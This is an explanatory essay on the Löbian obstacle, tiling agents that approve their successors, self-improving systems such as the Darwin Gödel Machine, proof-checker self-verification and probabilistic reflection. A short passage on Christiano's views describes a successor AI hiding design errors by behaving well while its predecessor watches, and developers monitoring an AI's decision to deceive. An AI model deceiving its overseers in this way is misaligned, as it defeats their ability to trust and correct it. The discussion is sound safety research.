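Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this idea, which they call model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. They use it in a version of their operating system that can also change its replacement mechanism. It relies on strongly inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory does not prove that they exist. Before installing a new version, the system requires a proof that, for every t, the new version stays safe through t further updates if there are t of these cardinals. Inferring from this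 proof that the new version really is safe for t updates requires t + 1 cardinals. The current version can assume that many, because it has to be safe for t + 1 updates, including the one that installs the new version, only if there are t + 1 cardinals.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reasoning principle but not the operating system. Whoever verifies the first version must also assume that these cardinals exist for every t. Their existence follows from that of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption that set theorists often study. Some additional assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second theorem, the logic that justifies the replacement mechanism cannot prove its own consistency.

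## Is the Löbian obstacle a claim about practical AI systems?

The Löbian obstacle is a result about a simple mathematical model of an agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not present it as a description of AI systems in use, and today's language models do not fit its assumptions. AI safety researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether it matters for practical AI.

It is easy to run three claims together here:

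- A formal system T proves □φ → φ only for the sentences φ that it already proves. This is Löb's theorem.
- An agent that acts only on proofs in T cannot, in the direct way, approve a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. This follows from Löb's theorem, but only for agents that fit the description.
- AI systems are like this agent, or will be. This is a prediction about engineering, and no theorem can establish it.

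A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it picks one. Neither step requires a proof that the output will achieve a goal, although the model may write a proof when asked. Löb's theorem therefore does not stop a language model from helping to train its successor or from stating that the successor is trustworthy, though that statement may be wrong for other reasons.

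### How the claims blur

*When AI Builds Itself*, a 2026 essay on AI systems that improve themselves, ends with a table of five ways the process might go wrong. It lists the status of the first, model collapse, as "demonstrated, partly quantified, published in Nature" and that of the fourth, the Löbian obstacle, as "mathematically proven, practical relevance contested".

Model collapse is the loss of quality that occurs when developers train generative models on the output of earlier models. The essay illustrates it with a short program that estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from 60 samples, draws 60 new samples from the estimated curve, and repeats. Each estimate of the variance is on average a sixtieth too small, so after 40 generations the average variance has fallen to about half its true value, and rare values have begun to disappear.

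In the Löbian obstacle, the parent already lacks the proof it needs in the first generation, and if it follows its rule, it builds no successor. The essay compares this to a software deadlock, where a program stops because it is waiting for something that never happens. That comparison fits better than the essay's conclusion that "error compounds across iterations" in all five cases, since no error grows this way in the Löbian obstacle.

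The table entry also combines two kinds of claim. "Mathematically proven" applies to Löb's theorem and the result about the model agent, while "practical relevance contested" applies to the prediction about AI systems. The two are easy to confuse because "system" can mean a formal theory or an AI. The essay's statement that a system "cannot certify its own soundness" is true of PA but does not automatically apply to a neural network.

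The essay warns against blurring formal and empirical evidence. It says that the work on the obstacle concerns first-order logic, not neural networks. The essay also acknowledges that it cannot confirm that the obstacle will appear in real systems. The table leaves out most of this.

### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject the idea that the Löbian obstacle will prevent anyone from building AI in the fifth footnote of their draft. Yudkowsky describes the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" in his covering post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A reply in the comments concedes that people might solve the problem as a side effect of other work.

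Yudkowsky defended the research by comparing it to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation of the game. Nobody can build that program, and being able to describe it is far from enough to build Deep Blue. But people who could not even describe it would be too confused about chess to build a real chess computer. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, people who can't say how an idealised agent should approve its successor are not ready to build a stable self-modifying AI. He acknowledged that nobody can be certain the analogy holds.

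Extra computing power does not remove the Löbian obstacle, because the proof that the parent needs does not exist. In this respect the obstacle fits the analogy with chess. The analogy is weaker for neural networks, because they do not carry out part of a theorem-proving agent's search, whereas Deep Blue examined part of the same tree of moves that a perfect player would examine in full.

### Do small risks add up?

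The main argument for the obstacle's relevance is that small risks add up over many self-modifications. Suppose each modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals. The total risk is about 1 in 100,000 after ten modifications, about 63% after a million, and nearly 100% after a billion. Tests can't easily rule out such small risks. It would take about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk per modification is below one in a million, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

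If the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, so a billion correct proofs carry no more risk of error than the axioms. This requires the axioms to describe the machine correctly, and Yudkowsky had in mind early self-modifications inside a computer chip, which is a highly predictable environment.

Several people questioned this argument in the comments. One noted that the risks might shrink quickly. If they were 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, the total would stay below 2%. Another replied that nobody had explained why they would shrink so fast.

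Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory, instead of logic. Fallenstein explained how this might work. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures an agent's quality, where 0 means a catastrophe from which the agent never recovers. Suppose designers can ensure that the expected value of X never falls from one step to the next. Since X is at most 1, the probability that X is above 0 is at least its expected value. An agent that starts at 0.95 therefore has at least a 95% chance of never reaching 0, however many steps it takes.

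Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the aim without explaining how to achieve it. Steinhardt answered that the restatement suggests methods, such as allowing an agent to take a risk only if it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. This exchange weakens the case for proofs in particular. A long series of modifications needs something to keep the risks from accumulating independently, but nobody showed that only proofs can do this.

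### Can an agent learn to trust itself?

Paul Christiano helped refine the tiling results at a 2012 workshop, but his *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* questions whether the problem is especially important for AI safety.

Suppose an agent A shares our values, estimates quantities as well as we do, and is considering whether to build another agent, B. How well things will go if B exists is a factual question, so A can estimate the answer without predictably erring in either direction. A does not need an axiom that everything B concludes is true. People have no such axiom about themselves, and they trust their own judgement only as far as experience has shown it to be reliable. Löb's theorem limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, so it does not rule out trust based on a track record.

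If Christiano is right, researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to AI that reasons as well as people do, or they can safely leave it to that AI.

Christiano also thinks talk of "billions" of modifications is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each would make an AI more than 13 times as efficient at designing AI, and its new designs would make the earlier work obsolete, so at most tens of changes matter. If each of ten changes carries a 1-in-1,000 risk, the total risk is only about 1%. Earlier versions can also watch their successors at work, and related changes tend to fail together.

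Much of this assumes that A shares our values and judges risks accurately. An agent that overestimates its successor's reliability could go wrong for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Christiano is most concerned about design errors that the resulting AI would have a motive to hide. Watching a successor is least informative in this case, since it may behave well while its predecessor is watching. But Christiano argues that such errors are probably much easier to avoid than bugs in general, and that developers could monitor the calculation an AI uses to decide when to deceive.

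Christiano grants that an AI might correctly refuse to make risky changes while less careful competitors move ahead, in which case solving the problem in advance would save time. But an AI that reasons as well as people can also work on making systems reliable, so he doubts that an early start would help much.

### One model among ten billion?

Jonah Sinick raised a different objection in the comments on the covering post. He argued that there might be 10^10 equally plausible models of future AI, in which case safety research on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The first bridge builders also faced trillions of combinations of designs and materials, but they could narrow them down by experiment, for example by ruling out every combination that used a material too weak for any design. Sinick expected AI to develop in the same way and suggested waiting until its form became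 clearer.

Yudkowsky answered that mathematical ideas carry over from one design to another. Otherwise, he argued, none of the previous 60 years of AI research could have been useful, since every new program is different. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs unlimited computing power but still helped critics state its flaws precisely. He hoped the tiling paper would help in the same way, even if its main result was a list of properties its agents lacked.

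Developers later built AI by training large neural networks, which do not resemble the paper's agents. This supports Sinick's point that the design was hard to predict, though Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would look like the model. It doesn't settle whether the paper's ideas apply to practical systems. The clearest case so far of their doing so is Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), who implemented a reflection principle in a real proof checker, but a proof checker is much closer to the paper's agents than a language model is.

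### From proofs to benchmark tests

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a self-improving program that does act on proofs. It can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now is better than continuing with the old one. Continuing includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worthwhile. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace the proof searcher too.

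Schmidhuber acknowledged that, by Gödel's theorem, even a machine with unlimited resources must ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. He thought this should not worry us, since people cannot do much without a proof either, but people often adopt unproved improvements. The Löbian obstacle can also arise when the benefit of a rewrite depends on the truth of whatever the new version will prove.

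Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool, for instance, might help a programming agent or confuse it, depending on the training of its language model. Their system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
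2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The archive began with a single agent that could run commands and edit files. This first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Progress soon slowed when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the modifications. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%.

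The Polyglot results also show a weakness of tests. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. This is probably partly because the search selected it for its score on those 50.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to approve a successor by proof. Its language model, tests and method of choosing agents also stay fixed, so no agent can change how the system judges the next one. Some later systems relax this restriction. Hyperagents, for example, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two more systems with Gödel's name, the Gödel Agent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The names refer to Schmidhuber's design and do not mean that the incompleteness theorems limit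 these systems.

A system that improves itself without proofs can still accumulate errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests do not measure safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every modification, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

### Checking a proof checker

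Gödel's second theorem does cause a practical difficulty when people try to verify a proof checker in its own logic. HOL Light is a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Every theorem has to pass through a kernel of about 400 lines of code, so a mistake in the kernel could let in a false theorem. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two similar results:

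- HOL with an extra axiom, which provides a larger infinite set, proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

These results are reassuring because almost all the bugs in HOL checkers had involved renaming variables. For example, a careless substitution can give two variables the same name, which turns a function that ignores its input into one that returns its input. Bugs like this lead to a contradiction whether or not the logic includes the axiom of infinity, so the second result covers them.

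A bug in HOL Light could in principle have let through a faulty proof of these results. Harrison thought a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere was unlikely to affect this proof. Another checker, Isabelle/HOL, can recheck HOL Light's proofs. Harrison's model left out the rules for making definitions. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added these rules and a verified implementation of the kernel.

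Lean, another proof checker, has a kernel written in C++. When developers extended it for Lean 4, they introduced some bugs that could let it accept false theorems. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker, written in Lean itself. It took 59 minutes to check Lean's main mathematical library, compared with 45 minutes for the original. Because the new checker is a Lean program, people can use Lean to prove that it works correctly, though this proof was only partly complete in 2024. Carneiro also aims to verify that Lean is consistent if ZFC with certain large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, is consistent. The "if" is unavoidable because Lean, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency outright.

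Even consistency does not guarantee that everything Lean proves about numbers is true. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The conjecture is a Π2 sentence, so a consistent system could prove it even if it were false. Earlier work had established that Lean is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. But two theories can be related in this way and still prove different theorems, as ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) do if ZFC is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean and ZFC with these cardinals prove the same sentences about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Someone who trusts what this set theory proves about numbers can therefore trust such a Lean proof.

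### Is the obstacle worthless if current models are not provers?

The Löbian obstacle can be relevant to practical AI systems even though language models do not act on proofs. An AI system can use learned judgement for most decisions and still require proofs for a few critical ones, such as changes to the software that controls its permissions. AI systems already help to write long computer-checked proofs, so this combination is feasible for properties that people can specify precisely. Because of Löb's theorem, such a system might reject a successor that its designers would approve.

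These points do not show that the obstacle deserves more attention than other safety problems, and Sinick and Christiano's doubts about priorities remain reasonable. But a developer who wanted an AI to replace its own proof checker without weakening its logic would face the same difficulty that Harrison did.

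## How do these errors distort arguments about agents that trust their successors?

The confusions about truth, proof and consistency reappear when people reason about agents that build successors. Five tempting inferences each rest on one of them:

| Tempting inference | What it confuses |
|---|---|
| A consistent successor is safe to trust. | Consistency and soundness |
| An agent avoids the obstacle if it believes, outside its logic, that it is sound. | Trust in a system, and trust in that system plus the trust itself |
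| No formal guarantee about successors is possible. | One unavailable proof and all proofs |
| An agent that cannot prove its own soundness must distrust itself. | Failing to prove something and disproving it |
| An agent can accept no proof from its successor. | Trusting all proofs in advance and checking one |

### "A consistent successor is safe to trust"

Suppose a successor has the goal of making a light come on, no matter when. It acts only on proofs, and it uses U, which is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is U. The successor could simply flip a switch, but it might find a proof that this plan works first:

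1. Write a program that goes through all PA proofs one by one and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1.
2. Wire the light to come on when the program stops.
3. Wait.

U proves that the program stops, and therefore that the light will come on. The successor wires up the light and waits forever, because the light staying off for any finite time doesn't contradict the theorem that it will eventually come on.

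A parent that checked its successor for consistency would not catch this. PA can prove that U is consistent if PA is, so a parent that uses PA + Con(PA) can prove that U is consistent. It can also prove that the light will stay off under this plan, because Con(PA) implies the search never succeeds. The inference fails at the step from "U proves that the light will come on" to "the light will come on". Since "the light will come on" is a Σ1 sentence, that step requires U to be Σ1-sound.

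A deadline would solve the problem. U can prove by calculation whether the light comes on within a million steps. The calculation shows that the plan fails, so a consistent U does not also prove that the plan works. The successor then has to do something else, such as flip the switch.

Deadlines also matter in the design of tiling agents. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the original version of parametric polymorphism requires designers to divide an agent's safety condition into time steps. A stronger version, which uses infinite ordinals, also allows goals that the agent must achieve eventually, with a deadline it can choose later. Some goals are still hard to express, and the post connects this difficulty with the procrastination paradox.

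Consistency is enough if the goal is that something never happens and the world is computable, meaning that a computer could in principle calculate its state at any time. If the goal is that the light never comes on, for example, the claim that a plan achieves it is a Π1 sentence, and a consistent system that contains Q proves such a sentence only if it is true. Even U therefore never proves that an unsafe plan is safe, although its false axiom rules out some safe plans, such as wiring the light to come on if the search for a contradiction succeeds.

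The parent needs a statement of the form "if the successor takes action b, then goal G holds". Fallenstein notes that this is a Π1 sentence if G is Π1 and a mechanical check can settle whether the successor takes action b.

But if the parent and the successor both use T, the parent still cannot prove that the successor is safe. T proves "if T is consistent, the successor never turns on the light", but, as in the example with two registers, the parent cannot prove that T is consistent. Fallenstein's infinite sequence of systems avoids this problem because each system proves the next one consistent.

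This method does not fully extend to conditions stronger than consistency, such as 2-consistency. No computer can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) study sequences of this kind for stronger conditions and investigate whether they exist when more complicated definitions are allowed. Those sequences would be of little use to a designer, since each agent has to be able to work out which system its successor will use.

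### "The agent can believe in its own soundness outside its logic"

Rogers (2021), in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that the obstacle comes from a poor model of how agents use logic. The symbols of a formal system have no meaning of their own, so an agent has to connect them with things in its environment. Its proofs are reliable only if this connection makes the provable sentences true. Rogers gives the example of a chess program that lacks the castling rule. Even if its reasoning is flawless, it will draw wrong conclusions about some games, and nothing in its logic can rule this out.

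Every agent that acts on its proofs relies on the belief that the proofs' conclusions hold in its environment. Rogers calls this a metalogical belief and places it outside the agent's logic, L. An agent with this belief should expect the conclusion of any proof in L to be true, whether it found the proof itself or received it from a successor. According to Rogers, this "immediately dissolves" the obstacle to trusting successors.

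Abram Demski, who also works on tiling agents, replied in the comments. Demski distinguished two beliefs that the agent might have:

- **"L is sound."** Adding this to L gives a larger system, L′, which is sound if L is. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, such as itself.
- **"L together with this belief is sound."** This belief covers itself, like the axioms of W, and adding it to L leads to inconsistency unless L is very weak.

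Rogers wrote that adding metalogical beliefs to L as axioms automatically makes the resulting system inconsistent, but this is true only of a belief that covers itself.

Suppose agent A uses PA and also believes that PA is sound. A can approve a successor B that acts only on proofs in PA. The difficulty arises when B wants to build its own successor, C, that also uses PA. If B does not share A's belief, it faces the Löbian obstacle. If B does share it and uses it to approve C, B is acting on something PA does not prove, and A's belief that PA is sound gives A no reason to trust that decision. So A cannot approve a successor that trusts others the way A does. The chain of approvals ends for the same reason as the chain from T₇ down to T₀.

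Rogers answered that B's beliefs do not matter as long as B hands over only valid proofs in L. B could even use an inconsistent extension of L to find them. This is correct if B's job is to find proofs, and it means A can benefit from a successor with far more computing power. But tiling agents also have to decide whether to build further successors, and the original parent may no longer be there to check their proofs.

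Demski also asked what the agent does with its metalogical belief. Rogers had said that the agent's reasoning does not change. If its decisions don't change either, it behaves exactly like the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper and does not build the successor. If the belief affects its decisions, the designer needs to specify which successors the belief allows the agent to approve.

Accepting too many designs for agents that trust their successors is dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the reasoning in the procrastination paradox depends only on an agent having enough trust in its successor's reasoning, not on the details of the agent's design. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually and believes that whatever its later self concludes about the button is true. It can then justify waiting at every step, so the button is never pressed, whether that belief is an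 axiom or is held outside the agent's logic.

Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in the original paper but disputed their relevance, arguing that a definition of trust is clearly bad if it implies that agents cannot trust themselves. Demski replied that the aim is to let an agent delegate critical tasks. Delegation seems the better test, because redefining trust does not by itself change whether the parent agent builds the successor. Demski later regretted insisting on a definition that makes Löb's theorem an unavoidable obstacle, and noted that the original paper says only that the theorem naively seems to present one.

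Rogers is right that a proof is only as useful as the connection between its symbols and the world, but this problem is separate from the Löbian obstacle. In the example with two registers, the parent's axioms describe the machine perfectly, yet the parent still cannot approve its successor. Conversely, an agent that had overcome the obstacle could still lose at chess because it did not know about castling.

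Rogers suggests that agents should treat the soundness of their reasoning as a hypothesis, test it in their environment, and revise their axioms or their interpretation when it fails. That is good advice for a chess program, which will sooner or later see an opponent castle. It would not help the successor waiting for the light, because no observation can refute the claim that the search will eventually succeed. Demski raised a similar doubt, pointing out that the meaning of an agent's symbols usually involves things the agent cannot check, such as uncomputable facts about numbers.

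### "No formal guarantee is possible"

Some people infer from the Löbian obstacle that no agent can have a formal guarantee about the agents it creates. One version of this argument concerns AI systems that simulate agents to predict what they will do. The simulated agents might run simulations containing further agents, and so on. Proponents conclude that nobody can formally guarantee the safety of the whole hierarchy without first overcoming the obstacle.

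But Löb's theorem rules out only one kind of proof. If T is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement that whatever T proves is true. A guarantee that does not rely on this statement may still be provable. For example, the proof about the seL4 kernel covers every program the kernel runs, including programs that simulate other programs to any depth. The proof is about what the kernel allows those programs to do, so it holds regardless of what they prove or whether they trust each other.

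A similar proof could help confine a hierarchy of simulated agents. It would not show that the agents have good goals, or that people can safely follow their advice. Those problems are hard, but Löb's theorem does not cause them.

The argument also applies the obstacle where its assumptions do not hold. A simulated person does not act only on proofs in T, and a system that simulates people to predict their behaviour does not first look for a proof that they are safe.

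Even agents that act only on proofs can sometimes "tile", meaning approve successors like themselves. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain agents of this kind can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic facts. Its example is an environment described by a causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which others) with a particular structure. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs.

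Someone other than the parent can also provide a guarantee. In the two-register example, designers who accept that T is consistent can prove that the successor never loses anything. They could then build the successor themselves, or program the parent to build it without requiring a proof. Their guarantee assumes that T is consistent, but every formal guarantee depends on some axioms.

### "An agent that cannot prove its own soundness must distrust itself"

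The word "trust" encourages this mistake. *Tiling agents*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that share the same axioms. It defines trust as the ability to prove formally that later agents' conclusions will be true, and calls the inability to form this trust the Löbian obstacle. People who do not trust a bridge suspect that it might collapse, but an agent that lacks trust in the technical sense need not suspect that its proofs might be wrong.

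In arithmetic, the claim that T is wrong about a sentence φ is ¬(□φ → φ). This is equivalent to "φ is provable in T, and φ is false". As Rogers noticed during the exchange with Demski, this is far stronger than a mere lack of trust. PA does not prove it for any φ:

1. Suppose PA proves "φ is provable in PA, and φ is false".
2. Then PA proves ¬φ, so by D1 it also proves that ¬φ is provable in PA.
3. PA therefore proves that both φ and ¬φ are provable in PA, and hence that PA is inconsistent.
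4. But PA is sound and consistent, so it does not prove that it is inconsistent.

If PA does not prove φ, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □φ → φ either. It leaves □φ → φ undecided.

U, by contrast, refutes part of its own soundness schema, since it proves both that 0 = 1 is provable in U and that 0 = 1 is false. This is about as close as a formal system can come to distrusting itself. Yet the successor in the light example still acts on U's proofs, because its rule requires only a proof in U that the action will achieve the goal.

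The principles an agent acts on can therefore differ from those it can prove about its own reasoning. Demski uses "aliefs" for the axioms and theorems that inform an agent's actions, and "beliefs" for those it explicitly endorses. The difference is like that between knowing how to ride a bicycle and being able to explain how bicycles work. An agent that acts on proofs in T can flip a switch once it has a proof that doing so will turn on the light, without first proving that T is sound. The obstacle arises when the agent's decision depends on proofs that it has not seen.

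A parent agent that requires a proof of safety rejects some safe successors, but it would be a mistake for it to build any successor it cannot prove unsuitable. If the parent reasons in PA and wants a light turned on, it might consider a successor that plans to search for a contradiction in PA and turn on the light only after finding one. To prove that this plan will fail, the parent would have to prove that the search never succeeds. That is Con(PA), which PA does not prove, so the parent would approve a successor that waits forever.

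### "An agent can accept no proof from its successor"

As Demski explains, the obstacle is about "trusting proofs before you see them". A parent can still check a finished proof line by line and act on its conclusion.

Löb's theorem is compatible with this, because T does prove □φ → φ for every φ that it proves. In the example with two registers, T proves

"if T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, then 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12",

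but it does not prove the corresponding statement for 3 and 5. A parent that waits to see the successor's proof needs only the statement about 2 and 6. A parent that approves the successor in advance, without working out what it will write, needs such a statement for every pair of numbers.

A successor cannot make an invalid proof valid, even if it is much more capable than its parent or hostile to it. But it can choose what to prove, and a valid proof may be of little use. For example, a proof that the light will eventually come on is little help to someone who needs the light tonight.

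The successor might also use axioms that the parent lacks. If it proves φ from T + Con(T), a parent that uses only T can verify the proof but can conclude only "if T is consistent, then φ".

A parent can trust all proofs up to a certain size, which is a middle ground between checking one proof and trusting all proofs. For any particular number N and sentence φ, T proves "if some number up to N codes a proof of φ in T, then φ", because T can check the numbers one by one. A parent can therefore approve a successor in advance if the successor uses only proofs with codes up to N and has a limited range of actions. In the crudest version, the parent checks every proof the successor could find, which removes much of the reason for building the successor. Truth definitions for formulas of limited complexity can replace this exhaustive check, but the parent still needs longer proofs as N grows.

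*Working through a small tiling result* describes a simple model in which a bot is good if it takes a chocolate and accepts only good successors. The post uses Löb's theorem to show that the obvious way of making such bots tile would require a theory that proves a falsehood. It tentatively explains this failure by noting that a proof of some fixed length would have to establish that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. The post regains self-trust by having the bot prove a statement about what happens whenever a new successor comes along, instead of one about all future proofs at once.

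## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

An agent that acts on probabilities instead of proofs can avoid the Löbian obstacle, but this does not give it a good reason to trust its successors. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails if "provable" becomes "assigned a high probability". Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not show that any such agent would approve successors like itself.

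Löb's theorem still holds for PA, so an agent that assigns probabilities and also uses PA cannot prove the soundness schema for PA. But it may no longer need the schema, because it can act without a proof.

### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Take a theory that assigns probabilities to sentences and has a symbol, P, for those probabilities. Löb's proof relies on three derivability conditions, and Armstrong's observation depends on what happens to them when "φ is provable" becomes "P(φ) is high":

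- D1 carries over. If the theory proves φ, it also proves that P(φ) is above 99%, above 99.9% and so on.
- D2 carries over, but the errors add up. If P(φ → ψ) is at least 98% and P(φ) is at least 97%, then P(ψ) is at least 95%.
- D3 carries over only with a small loss. If P(φ) is at least 95.1%, the theory is almost certain that P(φ) is at least 95%, but it may not be almost certain that P(φ) is at least 95.1%.

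Now suppose the theory proves "if P(φ) is at least 90%, then φ". To imitate Löb's proof, use the diagonal lemma to build a sentence γ that is equivalent to "if P(γ) is at least 95%, then φ". The theory can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose P(γ) is at least 95.1%.
2. By the weakened D3, it is almost certain that P(γ) is at least 95%.
3. Since γ is equivalent to "if P(γ) is at least 95%, then φ", P(φ) is at least 90%.
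4. By the assumption, φ holds.

The theory has proved "if P(γ) is at least 95.1%, then φ". Löb's proof would next conclude γ, but γ requires φ to hold whenever P(γ) is at least 95%. The argument does not cover probabilities between 95% and 95.1%. A smaller loss in D3 would narrow this gap but never close it.

A counterexample shows that no other proof can extend Löb's theorem to probabilities. The theory refutes 0 = 1, so it proves that P(0=1) is below 90%, provided it can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It therefore proves "if P(0=1) is at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem carried over, the theory would also prove 0 = 1. The same argument fails for provability in PA, because PA cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

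The counterexample also shows why D3 has to be weakened. If all three conditions held exactly, Löb's proof would apply and the theory would be inconsistent. Chalmers's argument that nobody can consistently be certain of their own consistency requires belief to satisfy all three conditions exactly, so it does not apply to beliefs with this small margin of error.

### Almost exact knowledge of one's own probabilities

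The counterexample is useful only if a theory with these properties exists. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that one does in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced it, describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Their reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

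if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

For example, if the theory assigns φ a probability of 0.3, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and likewise for any narrower range around 0.3. But it need not assign probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is exactly 0.3.

This margin avoids a version of the liar paradox that uses the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below 30%". A theory with exact information about its own probabilities could not consistently give this sentence any probability. If the probability were below 30%, the sentence would be true and the theory should give it 100%. If the probability were 30% or more, the sentence would be false and the theory should give it 0%. Under the reflection principle, the theory can give the sentence a probability of 30%, because it then assigns a 30% chance to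 that probability being very slightly below 30% and a 70% chance to it not being below 30%.

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem and does not show how to calculate the probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the draft, warns that the result does not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving the obstacle would also require a version that a computer could run and a demonstration of how a self-modifying agent would use it.

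Later work produced a similar tool, reflective oracles, which let agents have beliefs about agents like themselves. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* objects that both tools allow a kind of "prophecy", in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent that can foresee everything its successor will do can easily decide whether to trust it, but the Vingean principle requires trust without such foresight.

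### Trust in one's later probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that receives a growing list of theorems, such as those of PA. Each day it assigns probabilities to sentences that it may not yet be able to prove or refute.

The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Simple programs act as traders that look for patterns in the prices. For instance, if the prices of φ and ¬φ add up to much less than $1, a trader can profit by buying both, whatever φ means. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader with limited risk can exploit for unlimited profit.

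Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors come to trust their later probabilities. In rough form:

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The left side is the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". For example, an inductor may currently assign φ a low probability, but its current probability for φ, conditional on later assigning φ more than 95%, is at least about 95%. This is a counterpart of the soundness schema, with "the inductor will later assign φ a high probability" in place of "φ is provable".

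The exact theorem allows for exceptions. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ is false, so an inductor that supposes this should not accept φ. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one at p. An inductor assigns φ a very low probability if it supposes that the later probability is exactly 50%, but roughly 50% if it supposes that the later probability is extremely close to 50%.

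On each day n, a logical inductor that learns from PA assigns a probability to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, this probability approaches 1 as n increases. But the inductor's probability for Con(PA) does not approach 1, because its probability never approaches 1 for a sentence that PA leaves undecided. Reasoning with probabilities therefore does not amount to a proof that PA is consistent.

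Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge several limits that matter for agents with successors:

- The guarantees concern the long run. Nobody can calculate in general how long an inductor takes to become reliable, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.
- The algorithm does not make decisions. It does not even decide which sentences to think about.
- It comes with no guarantee about suppositions that turn out to be impossible. For example, once an inductor is certain of Fermat's last theorem, its answers about what would follow if the theorem were false need not be reasonable.

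The last limit is a problem for an agent choosing between actions. If its program determines that it will leave itself unchanged, "I modify myself" is a false statement about a calculation, but the agent still has to consider what would happen if the statement were true.

### When does an agent leave itself alone?

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, defines trust in terms of decisions rather than beliefs. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance, so whether it trusts the other depends on which modifications are available. Trust in this sense doesn't require a proof that the other agent's conclusions are true. The definition also covers an agent's trust in its own later decisions.

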